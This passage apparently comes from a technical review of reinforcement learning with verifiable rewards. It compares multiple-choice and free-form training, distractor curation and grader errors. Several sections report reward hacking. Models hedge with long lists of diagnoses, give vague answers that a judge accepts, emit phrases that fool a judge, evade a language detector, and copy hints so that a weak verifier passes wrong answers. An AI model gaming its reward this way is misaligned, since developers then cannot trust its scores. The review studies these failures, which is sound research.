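| Rule-based program | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| Small model trained to compare answers | 9.5% | 29.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.8% | 30.5% |

Multiple-choice training scored 25.2% on the same average. Training on the expression data scored higher than that with a strong verifier, but would have scored much lower with either of the weaker ones. The small verifier left the model worse than before training, although it agreed with human graders on 83% of a set of difficult cases. Verifier quality mattered much less for numeric answers. A developer with a weak grader might therefore get more from numeric questions, or even from multiple choice, than from free-form questions with complicated answers.

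### Do the formats work better together?

Multiple-choice questions might be useful because their rewards are clear. In *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards*, Qiu, Ting and colleagues (2025) combined multiple-choice questions with free-form medical questions that are hard to grade. They expected the multiple-choice questions to stabilize training and report that the combination consistently improved medical question answering for models of different sizes.

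The free-form questions used rewards that take little compute but may be noisy, such as a language model's judgment or Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two answers share by the number of different words in both. If the answer key is "twenty-seven rolls", the correct answer "27 rolls" shares one word out of three and earns 1/3. The wrong answer "72 rolls" also earns 1/3. Rewarding both equally does not train the policy to prefer the correct one, so including some questions with dependable rewards would plausibly help.

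*Reasoning over mathematical objects* found that adding multiple-choice questions to training on expressions and numbers lowered the average score from 29.9% to 28.4%. Even the scores on the multiple-choice tests fell. Training a separate copy of the model on each format and then averaging the copies' parameters worked better than joint training. The average score was 33.2% with the copies for expressions and numbers, and including the multiple-choice copy lowered it to 32.0%.

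These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Qiu and colleagues. GPT-OSS-120B was already grading the expression answers well, so there was less instability for multiple-choice questions to reduce. The researchers also capped training at 1,000 steps. If the joint runs had the same limit, each multiple-choice question replaced a free-form one. The multiple-choice set was already the weakest of the three.

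Akter and colleagues saw a more encouraging result from mixing datasets. They trained on a mixture that was three quarters MMLU and synthetic exam questions, with the rest from Natural Reasoning, a free-form set. MATH-500 accuracy reached 72.2%, compared with 22.0% from MMLU alone and 68.6% from Natural Reasoning alone. Training on the mixture may have run longer than training on the single datasets, which would account for some of the difference. Still, the drop after training on MMLU alone is weak evidence of how a moderate share of multiple choice affects a larger mixture.

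### The comparisons side by side

The changes below are percentage-point differences from the starting model's score on questions without options. Where a row lists two training sets, their changes are in the same order.

| Model | Training data | Change without options | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Liu and colleagues | Multiple choice / rewritten | −3.8 / +5.5 | ReVeL also rewrote the tests |
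| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Liu and colleagues | Multiple choice / rewritten | −1.6 / +6.7 | ReVeL also rewrote the tests |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Akter and colleagues | Half multiple choice / all free-form | +28.7 / +28.3 (MATH-500) | Half the data was free-form in both runs |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Akter and colleagues | MMLU / synthetic multiple choice | −26.3 / +5.9 (MATH-500) | Different questions, and no free-form versions |
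| Qwen3-4B-Base, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* | Multiple choice / expressions | +13.7 / +18.4 | Different questions, possibly with different key quality |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Taveekitworachai and colleagues | Multiple choice / free-form | +3.1 / −18.0 | The model exploited the free-form reward |

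## Can better options make multiple-choice training reliable?

Most of the multiple-choice runs described so far used the options that came with the questions. Guo and colleagues kept the questions and redesigned the options. They found that how well training works depends on how many options a question has and whether the wrong ones are plausible enough for the model to pick. Training with their improved options raised average accuracy on five medical tests by about two points over training with the original ones. But four of those tests were also multiple choice, so the gain may not carry over to questions without options.

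### How many options should a question have?

Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and held back 1,413 of them for testing. By deleting distractors at random, they made versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version and tested every trained model on all five. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | Options in training | Two-option test | Four-option test | Ten-option test | Average of all five tests |
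|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.27% | 67.82% | 52.44% | 63.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 79.95% | 69.96% | 56.19% | 65.46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 76.98% | 69.79% | 58.61% | 65.78% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.61% | 64.19% | 46.66% | 58.86% |
| Qwen2-7B | 4 | 72.15% | 65.15% | 48.57% | 59.20% |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.68% | 63.67% | 50.07% | 58.75% |

Llama did best on every test when it had trained on questions with the same number of options. Qwen2 did so on three of the five tests, and on the other two, the best training count differed from the test count by only two options. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved mainly on the number of options it had trained on. Two-option training raised its accuracy from 81.88% to 86.13% on two-option questions, but only from 62.63% to 62.92% on ten-option questions.

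Models trained on two-option questions learn to prefer A and B, which probably explains part of their drop on ten-option tests. It does not explain why Qwen2 lost nine points on the two-option test with ten-option training. Guo and colleagues suspect that the policy overfits to the number of choices.

Developers who don't know how many options a model will face can train it on a mixture. Equal shares of all five versions gave averages of 66.02% for Llama and 58.76% for Qwen2, close to the best single version for each. Developers can also add distractors. Guo and colleagues expanded the two-option questions back to ten options, using distractors from the model itself. On the ten-option test, Qwen2 then reached 50.71%, slightly more than with the original distractors, and Llama reached 56.12%, 2.5 points less than with the originals. Distractors from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B worked about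 as well as the models' own.

### How tempting is a wrong option?

Guo and colleagues define a distractor's strength as its share of the model's wrong answers. Suppose a model answers the baker question eight times and is wrong five times, choosing 72 four times and 33 once. Then 72 has a strength of 0.8, 33 has 0.2, and 117 has 0. The measure is relative, so a distractor that the model chooses only once in eight attempts still has a strength of 1 if the model makes no other mistakes.

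To test whether strength matters, they cut each MMLU-Pro question to two options, keeping the correct one and a single distractor. They then trained on these questions and tested on the ten-option version:

| Distractors kept in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest one | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| One at random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest one | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| Strongest one for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13% | 46.41% |
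| All nine | 58.61% | 50.07% |

Avoiding the weakest distractors mattered much more than finding the strongest, which did less than a point better than random ones. Distractors that misled DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, did slightly worse than random ones. Useful distractors seem to match the mistakes of the model being trained.

With the weakest distractors, the share of questions that the model answered correctly in every attempt rose quickly, and its responses became shorter. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model was skipping detailed reasoning. But the model learns nothing from a question when all eight of its answers are correct, so it may have run out of questions to learn from. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because weaker distractors also make questions easier.

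### Building stronger distractors

Guo and colleagues turned these findings into a method they call Iterative Distractor Curation. It leaves the question and correct answer alone and improves the distractors over seven rounds:

1. **Fill.** The method drops distractors that never fool the model in training. A generator, by default Qwen2.5-32B, writes candidates for the empty places.
2. **Test.** The model answers the question several times, giving only a letter. A candidate stays if the model picks it at least once.
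3. **Replace.** Once every place is full, the generator writes a rival for the weakest distractor. The rival takes its place only if it is stronger.
4. **Check for equivalence.** A language model compares each candidate with the correct answer, and the method rejects any that mean the same thing.

Finally, the method selects the version with the most effective distractors. If several versions tie, it picks the one the model answers correctly least often. It fills any places that are still empty with original distractors.

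In one worked example, a man becomes dizzy five days after treatment for a heart attack. The oxygen level in his pulmonary artery has risen, which points to a hole between the heart's lower chambers, and the question is what a doctor would hear. The correct option is a harsh, loud murmur at the lower left edge of the breastbone. Before curation, the model answered correctly every time. The generator proposed three other murmurs, two of which drew wrong answers from the model, and filled the third place in a later round. It then replaced two of the three with stronger ones. Its explanation for one replacement wrongly attributed the correct murmur to a leaking valve. The distractor still passed because the method only tests whether the model picks it.

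This creates a risk, since a model might pick a supposedly wrong option because it is actually correct. On 5,000 medical questions, the equivalence check caught 652 candidates that meant the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". They affected 222 questions, or 4.4%. But the check rejects only options with identical meanings. If the correct answer were "27 rolls", the option "fewer than 30 rolls" could pass despite being true. Guo and colleagues don't report how many such options remained.

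The process takes little compute and doesn't need a stronger model. Curating about 10,000 questions took an hour and a half on eight GPUs, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. Llama averaged 52.49% on the medical tests when trained with distractors it had written itself, slightly more than with those from Qwen2.5-32B.

### Does curation beat conversion?

For the main comparison, Guo and colleagues trained both models on MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, in its original, converted and curated forms. These are the average accuracies on five medical tests:

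| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options deleted from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options deleted, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Curated options | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The paper's headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points compare curation with no training. Compared with training on the original options, curation gained 1.73 points for Qwen2 and 2.45 for Llama. It beat the best converted data by 1.73 points for Qwen2 and 0.99 for Llama. For Llama, deleting the options and dropping unsuitable questions produced more than half of curation's improvement over the original data, even though most of the tests had options.

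The exception was PubMedQA, which asks for yes, no or maybe. Llama scored 77.60% on it after curated training, slightly less than before training, and 78.30% to 78.80% after training on the converted versions. Guo and colleagues attribute this to format, because PubMedQA and the converted questions both ask for short answers. By the same reasoning, the curated data had a format advantage on the other four tests. None of the five tests requires the model to state a diagnosis in its own words, the task where conversion should help most.

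Training on curated options gave stable results over three random seeds, with averages varying by about a quarter of a point. But the table of repeated runs lists 39.33% and 48.59% for the original options, almost exactly the untrained scores in the main results. If that column shows untrained models, the repeats don't confirm the smaller gain over ordinary multiple-choice training. A separate law experiment with a larger Qwen model did compare the two kinds of training over three runs. Accuracy rose from 68.32% with the original options to 71.05% with curated ones, a difference of about three questions on a test of roughly 100.

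### Fewer spurious rewards

Guo and colleagues also checked whether their changes reduced rewards for flawed reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged whether each response's answer and reasoning were correct, and people then verified its judgments.

| Change | Data | Pairs of responses | Spurious-reward rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options to ten | MMLU-Pro | 400 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| Original distractors to curated ones | MedQA | 200 | 0.260 | 0.110 |

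Both changes removed more than half of the spurious rewards. If the models had guessed blindly and reasoned badly just as often in both formats, going from two options to ten would have cut the rate to a fifth, or about 0.05. The actual rate was twice that, so some of the remaining rewards probably came from partial knowledge or cues.

A lower rate did not always lead to a better model. Qwen2's average score across the five option counts was almost the same after training with two options as with ten. Weak distractors hurt more than having few options, which fits the earlier argument that guessing mostly adds noise to training, while elimination biases it.

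### Why can finished models still exploit hard options?

Raman and colleagues warn against relying on harder distractors to prevent exploitation, because strong reasoning models still score above chance on MMLU-Pro when they see only the options. This is consistent with the results from curation, since a training method can reduce spurious rewards without removing every cue. Guo and colleagues still found spurious rewards in 11% of responses after curation.

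MMLU-Pro uses the same distractors for every model, while curation looks for wrong options that a particular model is likely to choose. But curation measures this only once, before training begins, and the model may choose those options less often as it learns.

Curation could also introduce new cues. Exam writers wrote the correct answers in MedQA, but a language model writes the new distractors, so a policy might learn to tell the two styles apart. A simple check would be to hide the questions and see whether the trained model could still find the correct options. Guo and colleagues don't report such a test.

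### Can the reward look beyond the letter?

Other researchers keep the options as they are and change how they reward answers. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) multiplies each advantage by an estimate of the probability that the model can solve the question. Lucky guesses on questions far beyond the model's ability then have little effect on training.

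Another approach is to reward agreement between the reasoning and the answer. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) has the model answer a second time from the same reasoning, with the options rearranged. The model gets a large bonus only if both answers are correct. This penalizes a model that argues for one option and picks another, or that favors options in a particular position. But a model that consistently finds the correct answer by eliminating weak distractors would still get the bonus.

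*CLARity* (2025) has a language model judge whether the reasoning supports the answer. One person graded 100 responses in each of two fields, and these ratings had an average correlation of 0.61 with DeepSeek-V3's. The judge is therefore useful but makes enough mistakes for a policy to exploit.

### Questions with several correct options

*CLARity* also trains on questions in which any number of options may be correct, including none or all. With four options, there are 16 possible answers instead of four, so blind guessing is much less effective. The model also can no longer conclude that one option is correct by eliminating the other three.

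Dang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Video Reasoning with Focused Thinking*, used questions that can have more than one correct option to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about videos. Few datasets have such questions, so the researchers made more by negating ordinary ones. "Why did the boy pick up one present?" becomes "Why didn't the boy pick up one present?", and every option except the original answer becomes correct. They then deleted some of the correct options at random so that a negation didn't always signal a long list of answers. But a model that can answer the original question can solve the negated one by selecting every other option, so the negated version requires little extra knowledge.

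Training on several-answer questions instead of single-answer ones raised overall accuracy from 32.6% to 41.1% when the model was trained with ordinary GRPO on questions from CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects. Accuracy rose by 14 points on several-answer questions and fell by one on single-answer questions, so this looks like another benefit of matching the test format. Several-answer training brought no overall gain with questions from STAR, another video dataset.

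Dang and colleagues also gave partial credit. If a model selects only correct options, its reward is the fraction of the correct options it selected, but a single wrong selection reduces the reward to 0. For example, if B and D are correct, answering B alone gives a reward of 1/2.

This rule encourages a model to leave out options it is unsure about. Suppose a model is certain that B is correct, thinks D is also correct with probability q, and knows the other options are wrong. Answering B alone scores 1/2 if D is correct and 1 if it isn't, an average of 1 − q/2. Answering both scores q on average. Adding D therefore raises the average score only if q is above 2/3, compared with 1/2 under an all-or-nothing reward.

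The results with ordinary GRPO fit this prediction. Partial credit raised accuracy on single-answer questions from 50.4% to 58.3% but lowered it on several-answer questions from 32.3% to 28.1%, leaving the total almost unchanged. When the researchers also gave more weight to the parts of a response where rollouts differed most, partial credit instead raised several-answer accuracy from 26.0% to 42.5% and overall accuracy from 42.6% to 50.4%. Most of the method's success therefore depends on combining the two changes.

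Partial credit has also had mixed results outside multiple choice. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. If the model was much more likely to satisfy one constraint than both, giving half credit for one could lead it to satisfy only one. But in some cases where one constraint was much easier than the other, the model learned to satisfy both with partial credit and failed without it.

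### Turning open-ended tasks into two-option questions

Some tasks, such as writing a poem, have no correct answer. Developers usually train on them with a reward model, which predicts human preferences. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) turn such tasks into multiple-choice questions instead. They show the policy a prompt and two existing responses in random order, one of which was preferred in an earlier dataset. The policy reasons about them and earns a reward if it picks the preferred one.

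They compared this method, VMR-RLVR, with training on a reward model's scores. The figures are averages over seven tests of writing, conversation and following instructions:

| Starting model | Reward model | VMR-RLVR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, general prompts | 37.47 | 40.76 | +3.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, prompts from the preference data | 33.85 | 35.60 | +1.75 |
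| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, general prompts | 28.99 | 31.29 | +2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, general prompts | 37.92 | 38.42 | +0.50 |

The averages need careful interpretation because they combine tests with different scales. Nearly half of the 3.29-point average gain comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41, while MT-Bench has a maximum score of 10.

VMR-RLVR doesn't eliminate the reward model either. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on two-option questions, the policy's responses became very short, as one might expect when a letter is enough to earn reward. To prevent this, they added a small set of open-ended prompts scored by the reward model and gave them a weight of 0.1 in training. The improvement therefore comes from the two rewards combined.

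In an example from the run without those prompts, the policy compared two recipes for herbal tea. Its reasoning favored the first, but its final answer was B. The instructions contributed to this mismatch, because they specified 1 or 2 in one place and A or B in another. If the dataset labeled the second recipe as better, this response would have earned full reward even though its reasoning favored the first.

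### What can a two-option reward teach?

A two-option reward can teach a model to compare answers even though half of all blind guesses are right. If half of the policy's comparisons are careful and always right, and the other half are coin flips, the formula in *Rate or Fate?* gives a gap of about 1.15 between the expected advantages of the two methods, so training clearly favors careful comparison. If the coin flips are replaced with a shortcut that is right 80% of the time, such as choosing the longer response, the gap falls to about 0.67 and the shortcut is much harder to train away.

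Learning to compare answers can also help a model produce them. In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write programs, then ran the programs to see which worked. They used reinforcement learning to train each model only to rank groups of four of its own programs, rewarding it for placing working ones above faulty ones. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's success rate at writing a program in one attempt rose from 65.4% to 68.5%. Supervised training on the same rankings improved the model's judgment but not its programs.

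Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a true/false version of this idea in *JudgeRLVR*. They trained a model to judge whether solutions to math problems were correct, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and then switched to ordinary RLVR. The resulting model averaged 79.8% accuracy on five math tests, compared with 76.1% for a model that spent the same number of training steps on ordinary RLVR alone, and its responses were 42% shorter. However, judging works better as preparation for ordinary training than as a replacement for it. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) found that training only on critiques improved a model's own answers, but much less than training on the answers directly.

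These experiments make it plausible that VMR-RLVR teaches something about writing well, but their right answers could be identified reliably. Zhang and colleagues instead reward agreement with a preference dataset, including any habits of the people or models that labeled it. Their pairs also come from existing data rather than from the policy's own attempts. Using the policy's attempts might help, as it did for Jiao and colleagues, but someone would then have to decide which of two new poems was better. For large-scale training, that would probably mean going back to a reward model.

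## What shortcuts remain when the options are removed?

Removing the options makes lucky guesses rarer only if many answers are still possible. Grading also becomes more complicated than comparing letters, and a model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Even if the grader makes no mistakes, a model can try candidate answers until one fits the question.

### Free-form questions with few possible answers

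Some questions list no options but still have only two possible answers, such as "Did the baker sell more than half of the rolls?" and "Which is larger, the number of rolls sold or the number left?" To test whether models had guessed answers by luck or remembered them from training, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) sorts the correct guesses by question type: yes/no questions, questions that name two choices, and everything else.

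Questions with numeric answers differ just as much in how easy they are to guess. Suppose a model solves each question below 20% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the possible answers. For the last question, assume it knows that the baker made 72 rolls and sold some but not all of them:

| Question | Possible answers | Chance of a lucky guess | Share of rewards due to luck | Chance that eight guesses include a right one |
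|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the baker sell more than half of the rolls? | 2 | 50% | 67% | 99.6% |
| What is the last digit of the number of rolls left? | 10 | 10% | 29% | 57% |
| How many rolls are left? | 71 | 1.4% | 5% | 11% |

On a four-option question, half of this model's rewards would come from luck, so turning the question into a yes/no question would make the problem worse.

A wide range of possible answers does little to prevent guessing if a few of them are far more common than the rest. For example, a problem might ask for the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest rising sequence that can be picked out of a list from left to right. In 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, that length is 3. It is also 3 in 381 of the 720 possible orders of six different numbers, so always answering "3" would be right 53% of the time. Longer lists spread the answers out more.

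*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) used this task in training. When the reward depended only on the answer, responses quickly became shorter. Adding a reward for format kept them long, and nearly all of them contained Python code, but the model didn't work through the code step by step. Both versions reached similar accuracy, and the researchers suspect that both relied on similar rules of thumb. Shorter responses alone would be weak evidence of that, since responses can also get shorter when a model becomes more efficient.

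A more serious risk, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is that on guessable questions a model can learn to guess in its reasoning instead of deriving the answer, which then limits how much it gains from reasoning for longer. Informed guesses could have this effect, particularly on questions where the model's derivations usually fail, but blind guesses shouldn't, because they mostly add noise.

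### Listing several answers at once

In the medical experiment, Taveekitworachai and colleagues rewarded any final answer that contained the reference answer, and the model learned to give several answers at once. If the reference were "27", this rule would accept both "27 or 33" and "127".

Under such a rule, each extra answer gives the model another chance to be right, with no penalty for being wrong. If a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 40%, 25% and 15%, naming only the most likely one earns an average reward of 0.40, while naming all three earns 0.80. Even when the researchers asked for a numbered list, the trained model still put several answers into single items.

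Doctors often consider several diagnoses, so the researchers also trained models to give ranked lists. When models were rewarded for including the correct answer anywhere in the list, four of them produced lists averaging more than 770 items, probably with a lot of repetition. One of the four, Qwen3-4B, raised its list accuracy from 53.01% to 71.60% this way, but doctors couldn't use lists that long.

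A length penalty shows how much the extra attempts helped. It multiplied the reward by 0.7 for lists of two items, 0.4 for three and 0.1 for four, and gave no reward for longer lists. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty had a list accuracy of 26.65%, compared with 59.82% without it. Its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions was also lower, at 30.05% instead of 39.29%, so the penalty did more than remove extra answers from the lists.

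Beam limits most answers to 200 characters to prevent this kind of hedging. For the few tasks with long reference answers, the limit is three times the length of the reference. A 200-character limit rules out a list of hundreds of diagnoses but still allows a short list such as "pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, heart attack", which is only 43 characters long.

### Giving the judge what it accepts

Taveekitworachai and colleagues also tried a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge during training. The reward was 1 if the first match to the reference was at the top of the list, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. The judge's prompt had 14 rules against gaming, including rules to reject items that combined several answers, used broad terms such as "infection", or repeated a diagnosis under different names.

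The researchers then repeated the training with a shorter prompt that left out these rules. The model learned to give vague answers or to put several answers in one item. This earned more reward in training, but the model's ranked-list score in the tests fell from 33.07% before training to 26.19% after it. The model trained with the full prompt scored 48.68%.

GPT-4.1-mini also graded the tests, using the full prompt, so the model trained with that prompt might have learned to produce answers that this particular judge accepts. However, a model trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge scored 48.00% on the same tests, almost as high as the model trained with GPT-4.1-mini. Changing the judge made more difference in other formats. Accuracy on ordinary free-form questions was 43.16% with Gemini and 30.36% with GPT-4.1-mini, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 33.11% with Gemini and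 20.49% with GPT-4.1-mini.

A judge has more chances to make mistakes when answers are longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer open-ended medical and science questions. A language model judged each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and these judgments determined the reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria on which the trained model had just begun to earn credit. They counted the credit as incorrect if three stronger models all rejected it.

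With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits in medicine that were incorrect rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits, but both made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer didn't state, or gave credit for a related topic.

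The stronger judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. When other strong models compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the answers from before training. Training mostly improved completeness, while factual correctness and conciseness declined.

### Finding the answer by search

A grader can judge an answer correctly and still reward a method that the question was meant to rule out. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry by looking for solutions that replaced an essential step with a guess, a search or an unsupported formula.

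In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, found that the percentage matched, and stopped without calculating the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out. This resembles substituting options into an equation, except that the model supplies the candidates from memory. The researchers' definition excludes eliminating listed options, so their figures do not measure how often models do that.

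To audit the solutions, they first had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 of them, one expert per solution. They then used these labels to refine the instructions for three judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, which decided by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions, so for solutions written by one of the three, the other two had to agree. The judges saw neither the reference answer nor whether the solution was correct.

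Shortcuts were flagged in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for HLE, a set of very difficult expert-level questions. These figures include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. Among correct answers to the competition and HLE problems, 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were flagged, compared with 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of the much weaker GPT-4.1's.

Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the judges caught only 61.2% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. But the judges also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound. At those error rates, the judges would understate the true rate only if it were above about 30%. If the true rate were 10%, they would flag about 21% of solutions. The very low rate on easy problems shows that false alarms are less common there, but the figures could still be too high for models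 with low rates.

The definition also covers some reliable methods. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one gave the right product. The researchers count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. Yet a number has only one prime factorization, so the final multiplication proves the answer is right. Rewarding this solution would be a mistake only if the aim were to teach the intended method.

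Answer format may affect how often models search. The flagged share ranged from 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, to 42% on the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest that models can search for whole numbers and names more easily than for formulas, but they don't claim to have shown that this explains the difference. Their grading also accepted numbers within 5% of the reference, which makes an approximate search more likely to succeed.

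They also tested whether models could solve problems without the shortcuts. Their strictest prompt banned guessing and searching and allowed the model to respond that it couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy came from flagged solutions.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR encourages this behavior, since a guess can earn reward but giving up can't. They don't claim to have shown a causal link, and they propose a controlled training experiment to test it. Comparisons between model versions don't settle the question either. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but it rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8.

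### Which grading errors slow learning, and which redirect it?

Earlier comparisons showed that rule-based checkers mostly err by marking correct answers wrong (false rejections), while judge models more often mark wrong answers correct (false acceptances). False rejections are much more common outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept, on average, 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

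False rejections usually slow learning rather than stop it, because a model can still earn reward by giving correct answers in a form that the checker accepts. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the checker rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model added repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

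False rejections can still do lasting harm. If a checker rejects every answer in some field, the model has nothing to learn from in that field. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with an ordinary rule-based checker finished with a score of 51.82%, compared with 54.46% when the checker's false rejections were repaired.

If a model finds a reliable way to get wrong answers accepted, it can learn to do that instead of solving the problem. A checker that allows a 10% error would accept any whole number from 25 to 29 for the baker's remaining rolls, so a model could earn full reward with a rough estimate. When Egashira and colleagues trained models using a checker that tolerated errors, it was accepting almost every answer after about 50 steps, and the models stopped improving before they had learned to calculate accurately.

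The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the final results. The researchers halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing errors in only one direction, as if the checker still accepted 28 and 29 but no longer accepted 25 and 26. The checker then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers think the one-sided reward pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

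A false acceptance does less harm if the model can't learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which incomplete tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. By contrast, when a judge accepted phrases that merely introduce a solution, 94% of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

When a grader accepts wrong answers, the average reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a grader accepts 60% of a model's answers and half of these are wrong, so 30% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 80% but 70% of the accepted answers are now wrong, only 24% of all answers are correct.

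*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports a much larger gap. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were correct and whose earlier digits were wrong. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of a small model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made this easy by first training the model on examples that copied the hint.

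Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't reveal such errors. The policy's updates depend on which answers the verifier accepts, so the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct, and someone has to check the answers in another way. In their experiment, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers and using the results to correct training raised correctness to 95.2%. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on every tenth step mostly prevented training from leveling off too early. When the errors would otherwise have caused collapse, the researchers had to use the checker on every second step.

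### Comparing the formats

| Format | Chance success | Systematic shortcuts | Grader error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | Elimination, working backwards, cues in the options | Very low if the key is right | Very low for grading, higher for writing strong distractors |
| Yes/no or a small range of numbers | 50% for yes/no, often 5–10% for numbers | Favoring common answers | Low | Very low |
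| Large numbers and expressions | Usually under 1% | Searching for a value, guessing a formula | Mostly false rejections, or false acceptances with a wide tolerance | Low for numbers, higher for complicated expressions |
| Short text | Usually low | Listing several answers, using vague terms | False rejections with exact matching, often false acceptances with a judge | Often a judge call for every rollout |
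| Long text with a rubric | Very low for full marks | Meeting criteria only in part, adding material to cover more of them | Many false acceptances with a weak judge | High, because the judge assesses many criteria |

Better grading does not always add much training time. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a small model that regrades only the answers a rule-based checker rejected. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

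In subjects where answers can be large numbers, free-form questions make guessing unlikely to succeed and take little extra work. The choice between formats is harder in medicine, where many answers are phrases. If the judge accepts vague or multiple answers, a model can learn to write them, so a developer with only a weak judge may do better with multiple-choice questions that have strong distractors than with free-form questions.

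## Does multiple-choice training leave a lasting habit of taking shortcuts?

Multiple-choice questions with strong distractors may be safer for a developer with a weak judge, but they would be a poor choice if training on them made the model look for shortcuts everywhere. There is little evidence of such a habit. One experiment produced a preference for option A that carried over to other subjects and persisted after retraining, but the correct answer in its training data was always A. Most other signs of a habit have simpler explanations.

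### What would count as a lasting habit?

A model has a lasting habit of taking shortcuts if it takes them in formats or tasks that it did not train on, and keeps doing so under a different prompt or after further training. A drop in free-form accuracy doesn't show this by itself, because multiple-choice training could cause one in two other ways. The model may have grown used to a format, or it may have lost skill at writing free answers. Suppose a model trained on multiple choice sees the baker question without its options:

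| Explanation | What the model might do | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with a format | Works out 27, then ends with "C" | Look for the answer anywhere in the response, or ask for it in a format that is new to all the models |
| Lost skill at free answers | Attempts the calculation but makes more mistakes | Give the model some free-form practice and see whether its accuracy returns |
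| Lasting habit | Skips the calculation and gives a plausible number | Count shortcuts on other tasks, under other prompts and after further training |

Practice might cure a habit as well as a lost skill, so someone has to count the shortcuts and not only the right answers. The wider option gap that Liu and colleagues found after multiple-choice training fits all three explanations. (A habit of answering when the model doesn't know would also count, but it needs tests of its own.)

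Familiarity with a format can account for most of a change in scores. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied models that scored higher on multiple-choice tests in other subjects after reinforcement learning on mathematics. When asked for a runner's average speed, one model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before training and put the letter B in a box after training. Both answers are correct, but a program that checks only the box misses the first one.

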